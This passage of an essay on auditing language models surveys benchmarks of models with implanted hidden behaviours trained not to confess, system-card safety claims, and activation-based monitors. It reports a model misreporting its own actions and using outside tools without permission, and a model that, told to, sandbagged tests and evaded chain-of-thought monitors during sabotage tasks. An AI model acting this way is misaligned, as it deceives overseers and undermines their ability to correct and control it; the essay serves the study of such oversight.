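A game with four human teams is too small to compare methods, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or excessive optimism when talking to Anthropic researchers, and had been trained not to admit to it. The auditor ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

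| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing activity along an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Tools that use the model's internals helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, the five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but a lot with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation.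 In one version of that model, they raised the auditor's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, because the auditor got ideas for questions from features related to regulation. However, two of the tools that use only outputs succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

Part of the difference may come from the auditor. In some investigations it saw a relevant feature, such as one for the format of programming competitions, and still asked generic questions. A more capable auditor might make better use of such clues. The benchmark also compares only tools that examine the model's internals with tools that examine its behaviour. It doesn't test searching the training data, which the full training specification would allow.

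In such comparisons, a tool may seem to reveal something about a model's internals that a direct question would also have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a rule the researchers had chosen. For instance, a rule might depend on three of ten facts about a car. Some models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give no explanation and some to give a false one. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

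When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that used internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The researchers also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

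gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information that the tool adds about the model's decision, measured in nats, beyond what the auditor already has. A tool that adds 0.01 nats can raise accuracy by at most about 7 points. Access to every weight therefore doesn't help unless a tool extracts something relevant that the auditor couldn't learn by asking.

All these results may depend on how researchers implanted the behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, tools that read internals worked much better on some of these models than on others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into a realistic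 stage of training instead of adding them at the end. They were much harder to find when a model learned them by imitating another model.

An auditor who finds nothing in a model's internals would therefore need to know how its developers trained it to judge what that result means. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. For now, these benchmarks give better evidence that a method fails than that it would work on a model someone plans to use.

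### Rules about training and models that already exist

Someone who prefers to explain networks by their training can fairly reply that each of these surprises led to a rule developers can follow. They can check fine-tuning data for harmful examples, avoid training a model on the outputs of a misaligned model that shares its starting weights, and word their instructions so that a model that learns to cheat doesn't learn to treat cheating as forbidden. When a model does go wrong, more training often fixes it. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the measured misalignment from a GPT-4o trained on insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, and neither fix required understanding the model's circuits.

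These rules mostly concern the data, the prompts and the starting weights, so they support studying the full training specification, but not the narrower view that the objective, learning rule and architecture are enough. Researchers found most of the rules only after a trained model had surprised them. People can now use the rules to prevent known problems, but in 2024 they had no rule about insecure code, even with the same information about GPT-4o and its training.

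Fixes also need checking, and in two cases only tests of the finished model could show how well they had worked. Chen and colleagues used their forecaster to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a dataset for training chat models, before fine-tuning on it. This usually reduced misalignment on their multiple-choice tests. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the original data, a difference within the margin of error. The Anthropic model that behaved well in conversation and badly on longer tasks had also been through a standard fix.

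Someone judging an existing model, unlike someone planning a training run, may not know how the model was trained. Many developers publish a model's weights without its training data, and an outside auditor may not get to see either. Even an auditor with a complete record would have to rely on forecasting methods that researchers have tested only on small fine-tuning runs. Knowing that training on bad advice can make a model act like a villain gives the auditor a reason to test for that behavior, but the result depends on the particular model.

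Behaviour is also evidence about the model itself, so the need for such evidence doesn't automatically favour interpretability. In *AuditBench*, the best tools used only behaviour. Internals have been most useful in these experiments when researchers used them to decide where to look, as with the toxic persona feature at 5% bad data and the word "Qwen" in subliminal learning. In both cases the researchers could compare the model before and after a short period of fine-tuning, which an auditor who receives only the finished model can't do.

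## What developers rely on when they judge a model safe

In these experiments, researchers had planted most of the faults deliberately, so they could check whether an auditor found them. A company about to release a new language model has no list of known faults to check against, so it has to judge the model from how it was trained, what the company can find inside it and how it behaves in tests.

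Developers publish much of their reasoning about safety in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. They want to release their models, so the cards are better evidence of what developers rely on than of whether the models are safe.

### Two models released in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The claims below come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals.

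| Model | Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Lacks the ability to help create novel chemical or biological weapons | Tests, and weaknesses it shares with an earlier model |
| Opus 5.5 | Has not led to a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development | Internal measurements and outside tests |
| Opus 5.5 | Oversteps its limits much less than recent models | Thousands of simulated scenarios |
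| GPT-6 Astra | Harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol | New training methods, then simulated attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | Changes to training data and grading, then over 54,000 simulated tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Takes fewer destructive actions in a browser or office software | Tests in realistic computer environments |

OpenAI cites training for two of these claims, and in both cases it tested whether the changes had worked. On the simulated tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The overview doesn't give the number of flags, so a reader can't work out how often Astra misbehaves.

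Even a perfect test record would leave room for rare failures. A model that fails at a rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is above about 3/n. After 54,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 18,000, or about 56,000 failures in a billion real tasks. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they may not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, when staff began to use it, in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

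Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment testing "still has limits", though it has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The independent evaluator METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study how far the model might speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its work gives no independent support for Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low".

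### How training and internals enter the argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins its argument about sabotage with what Anthropic expected before it tested its models. These expectations come from experience with earlier models, from what training rewards and from the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. The report then turns to the results of the alignment assessment.

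The same test result can support different conclusions, depending on how the model was trained. Suppose an audit detects a dangerous hidden goal 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If training makes such a goal 1% likely, a clean audit lowers the probability to 0.2%. If training makes it 20% likely, a clean audit leaves it at about 5%. What a developer knows about training therefore affects the final judgement even when it can't settle it. Nobody has reliable figures for the starting probability or the detection rate, so this example shows only how knowledge of training and audit results combine.

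The calculation also fails if the model can tell when it is being tested and hides the goal. The audit would then come back clean every time, so a clean result would leave the probability at 1% or 20%. Anthropic's separate report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", partly because Anthropic did not believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

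Examining a model's internals can help developers check this assumption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 presents interpretability methods as "practical tools", including attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity). According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of a later Anthropic assessment, in about 29% of audit transcripts internal evidence suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Developers can use a figure like this to judge how far to trust the audit, although they learn little from it about how the model works.

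Anthropic later raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in response to what models had done in a series of incidents outside the planned tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* had argued that Anthropic's own findings cast doubt on some of the evaluations behind an earlier "very low" verdict. It concluded that some verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, but not that the model was unsafe.

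OpenAI depends heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is text, so reading it requires no knowledge of features or circuits. But Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it asked for evasion, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It still concludes that developers need auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". Reading the model's activations is an obvious candidate.

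### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers write one before they start reinforcement learning on a frontier model, so they would judge safety before the trained model exists.

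The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the proposed requirements. Developers should clean their training data, avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models recognise tests. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade answers, and subliminal learning is a good reason to require this.

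Requirements on training are easier to scale than reverse engineering. Checking that graders can't see the chain of thought takes about as much work for a large model as for a small one, whereas reverse engineering a larger model seems to require a larger dictionary of features. The requirements also apply before a dangerous model exists. But choosing them requires knowing which training choices lead to which behaviour, and forecasts of this are still unreliable even for small fine-tuning runs.

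One response is to do a smaller training run first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Engineers can already use small models to set learning rates for large ones. It is much less certain that a small run will reveal misbehaviour that depends on greater ability or longer tasks.

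OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its proposal relies on containment and monitoring as well as training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company trains frontier models without live internet access because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company tests its barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. A good barrier protects people whether or not anyone understands the model behind it, so part of the safety judgement depends on neither the recipe nor the model's internals.

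### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI had the model's full training specification and weights, but Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company found the safety problems through internal tests.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but that improvement did not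 last through the next round of development.

Training may still explain what went wrong. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it finished a task, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. Rewards for persistence could plausibly have taught the model to continue when it should have stopped to ask. But this is a guess made after the result, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI had not yet investigated the root cause. The company planned to keep the base model and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

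The case shows that a developer can have the full training specification and still need tests to discover a serious fault. This refutes any claim that the specification is always enough in practice. We can't infer from the case how often developers are surprised, because faults they foresee and prevent never lead to a cancelled launch. We also can't conclude that examining the model's internals would have been useless or unnecessary. According to the reports, tests revealed the fault, but OpenAI may also have examined the model's activity.

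### Whether a safe model has to be readable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should not remain ignorant of how powerful AI systems work. He hoped that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI that could reveal a wide range of problems in a finished model. His argument is strongest for faults that tests tend to miss, such as a hidden goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations.

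The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), argue that safety requires a functional understanding of the trained system as a whole. They think explaining one aspect at a time won't provide this, and they recommend the strategies biologists use to find out how an organism is organised. A functional understanding requires less than a complete account of the weights, just as a physiologist can explain what each part of a kidney contributes without listing its molecules.

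Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that such an account is possible. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, with terabytes of weights, to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. This argument restates the 2019 premise and has the same gap, because it applies only to an explanation of everything the model does. A paragraph that correctly explains why a model closes a quotation mark would not let an engineer delete the rest of the model.

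A stronger objection is that a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, where accidents often happen. This is a problem for anyone who infers safety from a simplified circuit diagram. But tests can miss the same exceptions, and so can theories of average loss, so the objection isn't a reason to replace circuit diagrams with either.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. In one DeepMind test, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In another project, researchers spent months finding part of a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and their explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to look for patterns across many units that correspond to broad properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.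 Hendrycks helped develop this approach, called representation engineering. It also examines a model's internals, so the disagreement with Amodei is largely about how much detail to look for. The approach is not reliably better either, as the "honesty" direction's poor result in *AuditBench* showed.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind came to accept part of this criticism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They recommend starting from a specific safety problem, trying simple methods first and measuring whether they help. An explanation can be partial, as long as it improves a result that someone can check.

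### Checking a single property

OpenAI already uses model internals in roughly this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activity at every token it produces while using tools. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system looks for a few kinds of behaviour, such as unauthorised access and data theft, and adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors.

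In its simplest form, a classifier multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For a layer of width 8,192, this takes 8,192 weights, or about 16 KB at 16 bits each. A terabyte-sized model is about 60 million times as large. The classifier can be this small because the model already computes the activity, and the classifier specifies only how to read one property from it. In information-theoretic terms, it describes one property given the model, and that description can be short even if the model has no short description.

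A short check is useful only if people know how often it is wrong. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million actions, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If a second check keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms remain. That is few enough for people to review, although neither check explains how the model decided to do anything.

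To measure these error rates, developers need examples where they already know the answer. They can collect many examples of unauthorised access, but they have few confirmed cases of a model with a dangerous hidden goal. Models with implanted goals are an imperfect substitute, because results depend on how the goals were implanted. Error rates may also change with further training. Checking each action can't establish that a model will never do something, because that claim covers every possible input. Short proofs about all inputs give weak guarantees even for tiny networks.

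OpenAI has since proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first level would focus on a narrow property called monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour. Capability would be measured mainly by perplexity, a number based on a model's average error in predicting text. Theories of training are best at predicting averages of this kind, so they could help developers anticipate when a check is due, but whether the model passes would depend on tests of that model. The proposal still lacks a way to enforce the levels, and outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.
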